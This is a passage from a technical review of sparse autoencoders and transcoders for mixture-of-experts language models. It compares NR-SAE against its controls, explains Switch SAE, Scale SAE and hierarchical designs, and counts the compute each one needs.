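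The scores cover each expert's output separately. They don't measure how well the dictionaries reproduce the layer's output, because errors on different experts can cancel or add up when the outputs are summed.

The largest lead, 0.313 over the shuffled control in prediction, is the least informative. A shuffled bank receives the output it has to reproduce in reconstruction, but in prediction it receives only $x$. Because the assignment changes at random between sequences, $x$ doesn't indicate which of the eight outputs to predict, so the bank's best prediction is a weighted average of all eight.

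Suppose the eight outputs are equally long, at right angles to each other, have equal gate weights, and average to zero over the corpus. That guess, the mean of the eight, then has one-eighth of the squared length of a single output and explains one-eighth of the variance, or 0.125. Unequal gate weights or similar outputs would raise this limit, and a bank with four active features may not reach it, so the real score of 0.118 is this close partly by luck. Still, a score of this size is about what one would expect from a dictionary that had no information about which output was its target.

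The shuffled control is a fairer comparison in reconstruction, where NR-SAE leads by 0.131. Even there, each shuffled bank covers 128 experts with 512 features and is trained on only 625,000 outputs. The plain rank bank also covers every expert with 512 features per bank, but it trains each bank on 16 times as many outputs and scores 0.458. Some of the shuffled control's deficit therefore probably comes from too little training, although rank information may also help the plain rank bank.

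### Was the wide control fully trained?

The wide rank bank is the most important control because it stores as many features as NR-SAE. Yet it does worse in prediction than the plain rank bank, scoring 0.347 against 0.371. This is odd because each of its banks could learn the same 512 features as the plain version and leave the other 7,680 inactive, so with enough training it should do at least as well. The lower score means that training did not produce the best use of its features.

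So part of NR-SAE's 0.085 lead in prediction comes from learning faster. Bistras and Johnson apply the same caveat to the whole experiment, since training lasted only 611 updates and all the dictionaries shared one learning-rate schedule. They say the wide control might benefit from its own tuning or a longer run.

The wide control showed no sign of catching up. NR-SAE's lead in reconstruction grew from 0.028 after two million tokens to 0.037 after five million and 0.038 after ten million. Its lead in prediction stayed between 0.08 and 0.09. But the learning rate was falling towards the end of each run, which slows training for every dictionary, so these figures can't show what would happen over a billion tokens.

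Dividing features by rank may also waste some of them. An expert can have the largest gate weight on one token and the fifth largest on another, so a feature for its output has to be repeated in several rank banks. If each of the 128 experts needed its own features, a rank bank of 8,192 would have room for only 64 per expert, compared with 512 in NR-SAE. None of the three controls uses a single pool of 65,536 features available to every expert at every rank. Such a pool would take a lot of compute to score, but it would avoid the duplication and be a stronger test of whether dividing the dictionary by expert helps.

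### What an expert's identity gives away

NR-SAE outperforms the controls, which suggests that the router supplies useful information. It's less clear whether that information is about what experts specialise in or something simpler.

The experts may simply have different average outputs. The score measures variance around a single average for all experts. If expert 76's outputs have a different average, bank 76 can improve its score with one feature that is active on every token and adds the difference. A list of 128 average vectors would give the same improvement without any dictionary. Bistras and Johnson don't report how much variance such a list would explain.

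They do discuss another possibility. Each expert can write to at most 704 of the residual stream's 2,816 dimensions, so knowing which expert ran rules out at least three-quarters of the dimensions, even without knowing what the expert does.

This restriction could matter a lot. If the experts' subspaces were oriented at random, only about a quarter of the squared length of one expert's output would fall inside another expert's subspace. A bank that always serves the same expert can keep its decoder directions inside that expert's subspace, while a rank bank has to cover all 128 subspaces. Real experts' subspaces may overlap more than random ones, and each expert's outputs may use far fewer than 704 dimensions. Bistras and Johnson measured neither, and say they don't know how much of NR-SAE's lead the subspaces explain.

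There is a cheap way to find out, at least in part. Take the wide rank bank's existing estimates and project each one onto the subspace of the expert it is meant to describe. The true output $u_j$ already lies in that subspace. If $P_j$ is the projection, then

$$\lVert u_j - \hat u_j \rVert^2 = \lVert u_j - P_j \hat u_j \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat u_j - P_j \hat u_j \rVert^2$$

so projecting removes the last term and can never make the estimate worse. It requires no further training. If the wide rank bank's reconstruction score then rose from 0.481 to about 0.518, the subspaces alone would account for NR-SAE's lead. If it barely moved, the banks would probably have learned something more specific about their experts.

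### Small banks and few examples

Each bank has 512 features, fewer than the 704 neurons in its expert. This is unusual, because dictionaries are normally trained to separate more concepts than there are dimensions. If an expert's output combines a thousand concepts, its bank has too few features for each concept to have its own. In total, NR-SAE has 65,536 features, compared with 90,112 neurons in the layer's routed experts.

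Shabalin and Piotrowski advise using at least four features per neuron. Here, that would require banks of at least 2,816 features, five and a half times the actual size.

Larger banks would take much less computation than a larger dictionary for the whole layer. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an undivided transcoder with four features per neuron would need about 1.1 billion multiplications per token. Giving each of the layer's 257 experts a bank of 2,048 features would keep the total number of features the same, but each token would use only nine banks. Scoring their features would take about 38 million multiplications, roughly a third more than the experts themselves use. This is probably the best practical argument for dividing a dictionary as NR-SAE does.

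The harder problem is getting enough training data. With ten million tokens, an average bank receives 625,000 outputs and activates four features on each, so an average feature is active about 4,900 times during training. The corresponding figure for the SAEs from Zhuo and colleagues is about 300,000. A rarely selected expert's bank would receive fewer outputs than the average bank. Shabalin and Piotrowski usually train a transcoder on 490 million examples. Giving each Gemma 4 bank that many on average would require running about 7.8 billion tokens through the model.

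More data might therefore change the results considerably. It could help NR-SAE, because its banks were trained on so little, but it could also help the wide rank bank, which was trained on the same number of outputs per feature.

### Comparisons that nobody has run

Herbst and colleagues argue that researchers can interpret experts without training a dictionary, so an expert's own neurons are an obvious baseline for its bank of features. Bistras and Johnson propose keeping the four neurons in each selected expert that make the largest contributions $h_{j,i}\,w_{j,i}$ and discarding the other 700. If four neurons explained as much of the output as four features, training the dictionary would have had no benefit on this measure.

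The comparison wouldn't be perfectly even, because there are 704 neurons to choose from and only 512 features. A neuron can also push the output in either direction, while a feature's activation is never negative. In the transcoder version, finding the four neurons requires running the expert, which the transcoder is supposed to imitate.

For a fair comparison, the four neurons may also need a trained linear correction, as the pruned neurons of dense layers did in Shabalin and Piotrowski's work.

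It's also unknown whether the model's router selects dictionary banks better than a router trained to do so. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) uses a learned router to divide a dictionary. Training such a router on the same 128 banks would show whether the model's router selects better or only avoids the need to train another.

The third missing comparison is with a single dictionary trained on the summed output, like the SAEs from Zhuo and colleagues. Those SAEs explain 75% to 92% of the variance, but these figures aren't comparable with NR-SAE's 52% because they come from a different model and a different target, with 100 active features and 320 times as many training tokens. A fair test would require training both kinds of dictionary on the same Gemma 4 layer with 32 active features, adding up NR-SAE's eight gate-weighted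 estimates, and comparing each result with the actual summed output.

The summed dictionary would have one clear advantage in that test. If three experts push the residual stream in the same direction, it can describe their combined effect with a single feature, whereas NR-SAE needs one from each bank. Separate banks can also learn copies of the same feature, a problem that *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) addresses in dictionaries with learned routers. Bistras and Johnson haven't counted the copies in NR-SAE or tested whether people can understand its features, so the only evidence for it so far is its reconstruction and prediction scores.

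### Less arithmetic, but no faster

NR-SAE took longer to train than the wide rank bank, by 10% to 12% for the autoencoder and 10% to 16% for the transcoder, even though it scores a sixteenth as many features. Its encoder needs about 12 million multiplications per token instead of 185 million.

This may be partly because scoring features takes up only some of the time. Both dictionaries have the same number of parameters, about 369 million, and the optimizer updates all of them at every step. NR-SAE also has to sort the outputs by expert and send them to 128 banks, which replaces a few large matrix multiplications with many small ones. Accelerator chips generally handle large multiplications more efficiently. Bistras and Johnson list these among the likely causes but didn't finish measuring where the time went. They think specialised code might make NR-SAE faster, but they haven't written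 it.

### A theorem about sparse dictionaries and experts

*Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) proves that if a layer's inputs are sparse in some dictionary, an MoE layer with very small experts can approximate any linear function of those inputs. This is a theoretical reason to expect some connection between dictionaries and expert layers.

The proof is short. Suppose that each input $x$ is a combination of at most $k$ vectors from a dictionary $v_1, \dots, v_m$, and that these vectors have length one and are nearly at right angles. The goal is to compute $Ax$ for some matrix $A$. Build an MoE layer with one expert for each dictionary vector, where expert $i$ has a single neuron and computes

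$$E_i(x) = k\,(v_i \cdot x)\,A v_i$$

The router selects the $k$ experts whose vectors make up $x$ and gives each a weight of $1/k$. The layer's output is then

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} (v_i \cdot x)\, A v_i$$

If the vectors are exactly at right angles, this equals $Ax$. Otherwise, for inputs of length at most one, the error is at most $\gamma \lVert A \rVert$, where $\gamma$ measures how much the vectors interfere with each other and $\lVert A \rVert$ is the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector. Random vectors in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so Boix-Adsera expects the error to shrink as the dimension grows.

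If every input is one of $d$ basis vectors and the task is to copy it, this MoE layer needs only one active neuron. A dense MLP needs at least $d$ neurons, because its outputs have to span all $d$ dimensions.

The positive result depends on sparse inputs. Boix-Adsera also proves that for Gaussian inputs, which have no such dictionary, an MoE layer with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons can't copy its input accurately unless it has exponentially many expert combinations. Another theorem extends the positive result to some nonlinear functions, but the experts then need more neurons, depending on how complicated the interactions between dictionary vectors are.

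Boix-Adsera tested the idea on three small dense models by training new layers to imitate one MLP from each. Some of the new layers were ordinary MLPs, and others combined a shared expert with 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts. In Pythia-410M and Gemma 3 270M, an MoE layer sometimes did as well as a dense layer with eight times as many active neurons. This advantage nearly disappeared when random Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replaced the real ones. This is good evidence that the structure of real activations matters, as the theorem predicts.

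However, the theorem doesn't show that NR-SAE should work. Each expert in the theorem is a single dictionary feature, and the router finds the few features present in the input, as a dictionary's encoder does, so the layer is close to a transcoder. A Gemma 4 expert, by contrast, has 704 neurons, and the theorem doesn't imply that a trained router would sort dictionary features into 128 useful groups. It proves only that a suitable MoE layer exists. Training might produce a quite different one, and Boix-Adsera ran no experiments on models that already have experts.

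### Trying it on other models

Nobody appears to have published a dictionary for each expert of Mixtral, OLMoE or any Qwen model. The closest work is *moe-sae* (joelburget, 2024), a small GitHub repository with scripts for training SAEs on OLMoE and Mixtral. Its instructions include no results, and it is unclear from them whether the SAEs are trained on the activations of single experts. The evidence for separate dictionaries therefore comes from one layer of one model.

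Some models would make better tests than others, because the subspace restriction depends on how many neurons an expert has. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) lists the expert sizes for Gemma 4, Qwen3 and gpt-oss.

| Model | Neurons per routed expert | Stream width | Largest share of dimensions one expert can write to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 704 | 2,816 | 25% |
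| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 512 | 2,048 | 25% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 768 | 2,048 | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 2,880 | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14,336 | 4,096 | 100% |

In gpt-oss-20b and Mixtral, an expert has enough neurons to write in any direction in the residual stream, so knowing which expert is active doesn't automatically rule out any direction for its output. If NR-SAE beat the wide rank bank by a similar margin on either model, a hard limit on the experts' subspaces couldn't be the reason. Their outputs might still be concentrated in fewer dimensions, but that would be a result of training.

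## Dictionaries with their own router, built to lower training cost

NR-SAE uses the language model's existing router. A dictionary can also have its own router, trained along with its features. Such a dictionary is built like an MoE layer whose experts are sub-dictionaries, and it can describe a language model that has no experts. Researchers designed these dictionaries to reduce the compute needed for training and have tested them mostly on small dense models, so the results are only indirect evidence about MoE models.

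### The dense encoder

Mudide and colleagues introduced the idea in October 2024 with the Switch SAE. They started from an imbalance in how an ordinary TopK SAE uses computation. If 32 of 24,576 features are active, the decoder adds up only 32 directions, and only those 32 features need gradients. Earlier in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had written code that skips the inactive features in nearly every part of a training step.

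The exception is the encoder's forward pass, because TopK can't select the highest scores until the encoder has computed all of them. Once the other steps are fast, this step is the bottleneck for training speed, and storing the scores is the bottleneck for memory. For a batch of 8,192 activations, 24,576 features produce about 201 million scores, and TopK keeps only 0.13% of them.

### How the Switch SAE works

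A Switch SAE divides its $M$ features equally among $N$ dictionary experts. For each activation $a$:

1. The router computes a probability for every dictionary expert, $p(a) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(a - b_{\text{router}})\big)$.
2. It selects the single expert $i^*$ with the highest probability.
3. That expert scores its own $M/N$ features and keeps the $k$ highest.
4. The expert's output, multiplied by its probability, becomes the reconstruction:

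$$\hat a = p_{i^*}(a)\; W^{\text{dec}}_{i^*}\,\text{TopK}\big(W^{\text{enc}}_{i^*}(a - b_{\text{pre}})\big) + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Multiplying the output by the probability $p_{i^*}$ lets the router learn. A small change to the router's weights usually leaves the selected expert the same, so the selection alone provides no useful gradient. The multiplication makes the reconstruction error depend smoothly on those weights. However, a feature's activation then no longer gives the size of its contribution. At a probability of 0.5, the expert's activations have to be twice as large to produce the same reconstruction as at a probability of 1. Gate weights create the same complication for the neurons of a model expert.

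Mudide and colleagues also add a load-balancing loss, which encourages the router to use all the experts equally:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha\, d\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of the batch that the router sends to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability it gives to expert $i$. With 32 experts used evenly, both are 1/32 for every expert, and the loss is 1. If the router sends everything to one expert with probability 1, the loss is 32. Because $f_i$ is computed from counts, it has no gradient, so training lowers the loss through $P_i$, and the gradient is largest for the busiest experts. The factor $d$ is there because the reconstruction error grows with the number of dimensions.

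The results depended little on $\alpha$. Mudide and colleagues tried eleven values from 0.001 to 100, and $\alpha = 3$ worked best with both 16 and 32 experts. Text probably doesn't fall into 32 equally common kinds, so a router trained to spread inputs evenly across experts may have to split a large natural group between several experts or combine unrelated small ones. The experts of a Switch SAE are therefore not an unbiased guide to how a model organises its concepts.

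### Counting the operations

Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A dense SAE has $Md$ encoder weights and as many decoder weights, so it needs $12Md$ operations per activation. A Switch SAE uses the router's $dN$ weights and one expert's $2Md/N$ weights, which gives

$$6\left(dN + \frac{2Md}{N}\right)$$

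GPT-2 small has a residual stream of width 768, so a dense dictionary of 24,576 features takes 12 × 24,576 × 768 operations, or about 226 million. With 32 experts, the router has 24,576 weights and the selected expert has 1,179,648. Multiplying their sum by six gives about 7.2 million operations, a reduction by a factor of 31. The other rows below use the same formula.

| Dictionary experts | Operations per activation | Reduction | Router's share of the cost |
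|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense) | 226 million | | |
| 8 | 28 million | 8.0× | 0.1% |
| 32 | 7.2 million | 31× | 2% |
| 128 | 2.4 million | 96× | 25% |
| 512 | 2.8 million | 81× | 84% |

Mudide and colleagues leave the router out of their compute estimates because it has so few weights, and they report a reduction of up to 128-fold for 128 experts. But the router runs in full on every activation, and including it lowers the reduction to 96-fold. Compute is lowest when $N = \sqrt{2M}$, about 222 experts here, and the reduction can't exceed 111-fold. Beyond that point, additional experts add more router compute than they save elsewhere.

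The dense figure of 226 million operations is also too high for a well-written SAE, because it leaves out the optimisations by Gao and colleagues. With their code, a dense SAE needs about 38 million operations, little more than the encoder's forward pass. The same optimisations would reduce the 32-expert Switch SAE to around 1.5 million, so routing would still reduce the operations by a factor of about 25, instead of 31.

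Giving each of the wide Qwen-Scope dictionaries 64 experts and a router would reduce the computation needed to score features at all 48 layers of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B from 13 billion multiplications per token to about 0.2 billion.

### Cheaper for the same error, worse for the same size

Mudide and colleagues trained their main Switch SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using about 820 million tokens of web text. With 32 active features, a Switch SAE often took about a tenth as much compute as a dense TopK SAE to reach the same reconstruction error.

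They also ran two comparisons across a range of L0 values. In the first, the dense and Switch SAEs used equal compute per activation. The dense SAEs had 24,576 features, and so did each of the two, four or eight experts in the Switch SAEs. The Switch SAEs had lower error and higher loss recovered, and they improved as the number of experts grew. But the largest Switch SAEs had 196,608 features, eight times as many as the dense SAEs, and the weights for all of them take up memory.

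In the second comparison, every dictionary had 24,576 features in total, and the Switch SAEs divided them among 16 to 128 experts. The Switch SAEs were consistently somewhat worse than the dense TopK SAE but mostly better than two older designs. The gap with the TopK SAE narrowed as the dictionaries got larger. Mudide and colleagues think it may become negligible in large-scale training runs, but their dictionaries were much smaller than those researchers now train on MoE models.

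### Residual stream and layer outputs

How much routing worsens a dictionary depends on where in the model it is trained. Mudide and colleagues trained dense and eight-expert dictionaries of equal width, with 64 active features, at several points in GPT-2 and at one layer of the dense model Gemma 2 2B.

| Model and layer | Site | Explained variance, dense | Explained variance, Switch | Loss recovered, dense | Loss recovered, Switch |
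|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2 | Residual stream | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2, 2 | MLP output | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.701 |
| GPT-2, 4 | Residual stream | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2, 4 | MLP output | 0.877 | 0.819 | 0.853 | 0.777 |
| GPT-2, 8 | Residual stream | 0.989 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| GPT-2, 8 | MLP output | 0.782 | 0.733 | 0.868 | 0.801 |
| GPT-2, 10 | Residual stream | 0.973 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.977 |
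| GPT-2, 10 | MLP output | 0.855 | 0.828 | 0.859 | 0.812 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | Residual stream | 0.961 | 0.955 | 0.991 | 0.989 |

At layer 8, explained variance falls by only 0.002 on the residual stream, but by 0.049 on the MLP output and 0.043 on the attention output (from 0.846 to 0.803).

Part of this contrast comes from how the scores work. At layer 8, unexplained variance rises by about a fifth in both places, from 1.1% to 1.3% on the residual stream and from 21.8% to 26.7% on the MLP output. The residual stream seems almost unaffected because the dense SAE already explains nearly all of its variance, possibly helped by a few very large activations of the kind that Delisle and Tan describe. At layer 4, though, the contrast holds in relative as well as absolute terms, since unexplained variance rises by almost half on the MLP output and barely changes on the residual stream.

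The MLP output at layer 2 shows how little explained variance can reveal. It falls from 0.999 to 0.998, while loss recovered falls from 0.888 to 0.701. (Loss recovered has a different baseline at each site, so it is safest to compare the dense and Switch figures within a row.)

The output of an MoE layer is the counterpart of an MLP output, so a Switch SAE may have the same problem there. The savings would also be most useful there. The SAEs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on layer outputs have about a million features each, and scoring them all takes 2.1 billion multiplications per token for a single layer. Their SAE at layer 30 leaves about 25% of the variance unexplained. If routing increased that by a fifth, as it did at layer 8 of GPT-2, about 30% would be unexplained.

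An MoE layer might suit a learned router better than these results suggest. Its outputs come from different combinations of model experts, so they may already fall into groups that a router could learn. Training a Switch SAE and a dense SAE of the same width on one MoE layer would be enough to test this.

### Duplicate features

Mudide and colleagues suspect that a Switch SAE does worse than a dense SAE of the same size because its experts duplicate features. Only one expert runs on each activation, so that expert must have every feature needed to reconstruct the activation. If one expert handles text about fruit and another handles text about cars, both need a plural-noun feature, because both kinds of text contain plural nouns. Avoiding all duplication would require dividing the features into groups so that features from different groups never occur together, which isn't possible for the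 features of language.

Mudide and colleagues counted a feature as a duplicate if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any other feature in the dictionary. Essentially no features in dense TopK SAEs were duplicates, compared with 5% to 10% in Switch SAEs of the same width. The share in Switch SAEs was lower at larger L0 values.

A few common features are enough to produce this many copies. If all 32 experts need the same 50 features, the dictionary holds 32 near-identical copies of each. Those 1,600 directions make up 6.5% of the total, and 1,550 of them are redundant. If copies instead come in pairs, only half of the near-identical features are redundant. Mudide and colleagues estimate that up to 10% of capacity is lost.

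Weaker similarities are also widespread. In a Switch SAE with 16 experts, Mudide and colleagues compared each expert's features with their nearest neighbours in every other expert. All pairs of experts were more alike than random blocks of a dense SAE, which had an average similarity of about 0.2. Some experts were fairly distinctive, while others were nearly copies of each other.

Two features with a high cosine similarity may still have different functions, however. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which measures redundancy at thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9, reports feature pairs with similar decoder directions in ordinary SAEs too. In 21.5% of these pairs, the two features were active at largely separate positions. For example, one TopK SAE on the small model Pythia-160M had a feature for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". The paper calls this sharding, meaning that a dictionary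 splits one concept into several features that each also require some unrelated context.

Routing in a Switch SAE makes this kind of split unavoidable. Copies in different experts can never be active on the same token, because only one expert runs on each token. Each copy therefore represents the concept together with the condition that the router selected its expert.

Mudide and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of 1,000 random features and asked it to predict whether each feature would be active in a passage. Switch and dense features scored about the same at equal compute. At equal width, the model's predictions for Switch features were more accurate than those for dense features on passages where the feature was active, but less accurate on passages where it was not. Mudide and colleagues attribute this difference to duplicates of frequent features, which are easy to detect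 but prone to false positives.

For example, this could happen with punctuation. If an expert has its own copy of a full-stop feature, that copy is active only on the full stops that the router sends to that expert. An explainer given only those examples will probably label the feature "full stops". The scorer will then predict activity on every full stop, including those routed to other experts.

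Duplicates also distort averages, because a clear feature with 32 copies counts 32 times. And they make a dictionary harder to use, because a researcher would have to find every copy of a feature to suppress a concept in the model. Mudide and colleagues mention this as a possible problem but did not test steering.

### Several experts at once

*Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, November 2025) proposes Scale SAE, which runs several dictionary experts on each activation to reduce duplication between them. For example, a plural-noun feature in one expert can be active alongside a fruit feature in another, so the fruit expert doesn't need its own plural-noun feature.

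The router selects a set $\mathcal{T}$ of $e$ experts. All of them score their features, and a single TopK chooses the highest scores from the combined list. The output is

$$\hat a = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} p_i(a)\, W_i^{\text{dec}}\, z_i$$

where $z_i$ contains the scores that expert $i$ has left after the selection. Because TopK is global, one expert can supply 20 of the 32 active features and another only one. NR-SAE gives each of its open banks exactly four places. But TopK ranks the scores before the probabilities come in, so a feature from an improbable expert can take up a place and then contribute very little.

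Running several small experts at once also gives far more flexibility for the same number of features scored. In a Switch SAE with 32 experts of 768 features each, an activation can use one of 32 fixed sets of features. With 256 experts of 96 features each and eight running at once, an activation still gets 768 features, but from about 410 trillion possible sets. Designers of MoE language models use many small experts for the same reason.

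The second part of Scale SAE, called feature scaling, is meant to make features within an expert less alike. It splits an expert's encoder matrix $W_i$ into $\overline W_i$, in which every row is the average of the expert's encoder directions, and the deviations from that average. It then enlarges the deviations:

$$\widehat W_i = \overline W_i + (1 + \omega)\,(W_i - \overline W_i)$$

Training sets the value of $\omega$. The encoder directions $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.6 and an average of $(1, 0)$. With $\omega = 1$, their deviations from the average double, and the directions become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, which are at right angles. In the experiments, $\omega$ always ended up positive and was larger when more experts ran at once.

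For any fixed $\omega$ other than −1, an ordinary encoder could learn $\widehat W_i$ directly, so the formula doesn't let the dictionary represent anything new. If feature scaling helps, it must be by changing the course of training, for example by making the deviations change faster. Tuning the learning rate might have some of the same effect, so it would be a useful control.

### How good is the evidence for Scale SAE?

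According to the abstract, reconstruction error is 24% lower and redundancy 99% lower than in existing dictionaries with learned routers. In the detailed results, error is 37%, 42% and 43% below the next-best baseline at L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. Redundancy is the share of features with a neighbour above 0.9, as in the Switch SAE experiments. If that share started at 10%, a 99% reduction would leave about 25 duplicates in a dictionary of 24,576 features.

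The dense baseline is a serious weakness of these comparisons. Xu and colleagues matched all the dictionaries by compute. Scale SAE has 24,576 features and scores 768 of them per activation, so they gave the dense TopK SAE 768 features in total. The activations also have 768 dimensions, and hardly anyone would choose to train a dictionary with no more features than dimensions. The dense SAEs in the Switch SAE experiments had 32 times as many features on the same layer of the same model.

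The Switch SAE result is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. In *Beyond Redundancy*, a Switch SAE with 32 experts and 24,576 features fails to beat the dense SAE with 768 features. Mudide and colleagues tested the same configuration at the same layer and found it only slightly worse than a dense TopK SAE with 24,576 features. A dense SAE that large should be far better than one with 768 features, so the Switch SAE should have beaten the small one easily. Xu and colleagues report that training was unstable whenever only one expert ran, so their Switch baseline may have trained badly, which would exaggerate Scale SAE's advantage.

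Scale SAE's results on loss recovered were less impressive. On biomedical questions, it was roughly level with the 768-feature dense SAE, despite having 32 times as many features. It was slightly behind at an L0 of 4 or less and ahead at 8 or more.

The ablations are more convincing because they compare versions of the same design. Most of the improvement came from running two experts instead of one, and running more added little. With 16 experts running, performance dropped sharply in some settings, and feature scaling nearly removed that drop, lowering the error by 10.9% on average. At an L0 of 16, feature scaling also cut the share of near-duplicate features by more than half. Replacing the average in the formula with a learned matrix worked about as well, but an identity matrix worked much worse.

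Fewer duplicates probably don't account for the whole gain. If copies waste at most 10% of a Switch SAE's features, removing them effectively makes the dictionary about a tenth larger, which alone is unlikely to cut the error by 40%. The much larger number of possible feature sets seems a better explanation, along with whatever went wrong in training the baseline.

In one worked example of how the experts specialise, the router selected eight experts for the word "apples" in a sentence about liking apples and hating oranges. Expert 0 supplied features for plural nouns, countable nouns, plants and fruits. Expert 61 had a feature for words ending in "s". Expert 50 supplied two features for Apple, the company, which are irrelevant here and seem to duplicate each other. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and also note that expert 0 mixes grammar with meaning. So a dictionary expert doesn't necessarily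 correspond to a subject area, even when there is little duplication between experts.

### Using features as the router

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small sub-dictionary to each feature of an ordinary SAE. The sub-dictionary runs only if its parent feature is active, so this hierarchical dictionary needs no separate router. For example, one parent feature responds to marriage and has sub-features for weddings, engagements and divorce.

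For an activation $a$, the output is

$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{T}} \Big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(V_j\, a) \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of active parents, and $z_j$ and $d_j$ are a parent's activation and decoder direction. $V_j$ compresses the activation to four or eight numbers, $\text{SAE}_j$ selects a single sub-feature from 16 or 64, and $U_j$ expands the result to full size. With 16,384 parents and 16 sub-features each, the dictionary has about 279,000 features. When 32 parents are active, the compression means that running the sub-dictionaries adds less than 2% to the computation needed to score the parents.

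On Gemma 2 2B, Muchane and colleagues' hierarchical SAE matched the reconstruction quality of a standard SAE with a quarter of the compute. The comparison favors the hierarchical SAE, though, because each of its 32 active parent features can add a sub-feature, giving it up to 64 active features against 32 in the standard SAE.

The hierarchy also reduced duplication across languages. Standard SAEs often have separate features for the same thing in different languages, such as a French and an English full stop. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest features at the end of each version. Between English and French, an average of 9.8 of the 16 features were in only one language's top eight for the standard SAE, compared with 8.4 for the hierarchical one.

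Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, use a similar rule to improve structure rather than to reduce training compute. A child feature can be active only if its parent is. They found that two features can satisfy this rule without being related. For example, one parent responded to times and dates, while one of its children responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The child was active only where the parent was weakly active for no apparent reason. They therefore designed the training loss so that parents and children must also build up the reconstruction together.

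A Switch SAE balances load by pushing the router to spread activations evenly across experts of equal size. Cao and colleagues move features instead of activations. During training, they periodically take child features that have been inactive for more than ten million tokens and reassign them to parents with a large accumulated error, so common or complicated concepts can have many children and rare ones only a few. A routed dictionary with experts of different sizes might benefit from the same idea, especially if the text divides unevenly among them.

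### Saving computation without a router

Two other designs reduce costs without skipping any sub-dictionaries. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, build each feature's score from two shared scores. Their encoder is divided into $h$ groups, each with $m$ directions of one type and $n$ of another. Every pair within a group defines a feature. If the two scores are $u$ and $v$, the feature's score is

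$$\sqrt{u\,v} \quad \text{if } u > 0 \text{ and } v > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The dictionary has $hmn$ features, but its encoder computes only $h(m+n)$ dot products. With $m = n = 4$, each group of 16 features needs eight dot products instead of 16. Kurochkin and colleagues cut the encoder's operations by more than 40% while losing less than 1% of explained variance on two dense models. They also used their encoder inside an eight-expert Switch SAE, where it did about as well as the usual encoder and occasionally better, so the two savings can be combined.

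This form of encoder could also be useful for MoE layers because it gives each feature two linear scores, which would let a transcoder feature single out opening brackets in Java. An ordinary transcoder feature can't do this because it has only one score. If $u$ measures how far the text exceeds the router's threshold for Java and $v$ measures how much the token looks like an opening bracket, the feature is active only when both are positive. Kurochkin and colleagues trained only autoencoders, so this idea remains untested.

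*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces storage, which routing does not. Each decoder direction has only a few non-zero entries, in positions chosen at random before training. On the dense Qwen2.5-3B, directions with seven non-zero entries needed 293 times fewer learned decoder values than full ones. The dictionary kept 84% of the loss recovered by a dense SAE. Allowing more non-zero entries per direction steadily reduced this considerable loss of quality.

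### Fewer operations, but how much less time?

The savings reported for the Switch SAE are all counts of operations, and Mudide and colleagues did not publish training times. They expect real speed-ups in very large runs, where each dictionary expert could run on its own processor. Scale SAE's comparisons also use operation counts, which are only approximately equal. Its version with 256 experts needs about 14% more operations than the Switch SAE under the operation-count formula, because its router is eight times as large.

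Scoring fewer features does not always shorten training. Bistras and Johnson found that NR-SAE, which uses the model's router, took longer to train than a control that scored 16 times as many features. A Switch SAE also replaces one large matrix multiplication with sorting and many small multiplications. With 32 experts and a batch of 8,192 activations, each small multiplication involves about 256 activations and 768 features.

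The same problem occurs in image classifiers. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026) compares a network that runs two of its eight experts with one that runs all eight. The first should need a quarter of the expert computation, but in measurements on both GPUs and CPUs, the routing overhead cancelled the saving. The network that ran every expert was about as fast as a dense one. These were small models at inference, so the result may not carry over to training a very wide dictionary, where there is far more arithmetic to save.

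There seems to be no published measurement of a routed dictionary training faster because of its router. The few favourable timings may have other causes. Muchane and colleagues report that their hierarchical SAE trained slightly faster than a standard one, but they explain that the standard SAE used an extra loss against dead features, which took a lot of memory in their simple implementation. Kurochkin and colleagues timed complete training steps on identical hardware and found that their encoder's advantage over a TopK SAE grew with the width of the activations. But that encoder replaces one large multiplication with a smaller one and needs no sorting.

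Even a perfectly efficient router would reduce only part of the computation, because training also requires running the language model to produce the activations. For GPT-2 small, running the first eight layers takes roughly 110 million operations per token. By the compute formula, using 32 experts cuts the dictionary's share by a factor of 31, from 226 million operations to 7 million, but cuts the total by a factor of less than three, from about 340 million to 120 million. Researchers who save the activations and reuse them for many dictionaries can spread the model's computation across them and get closer to the full saving.

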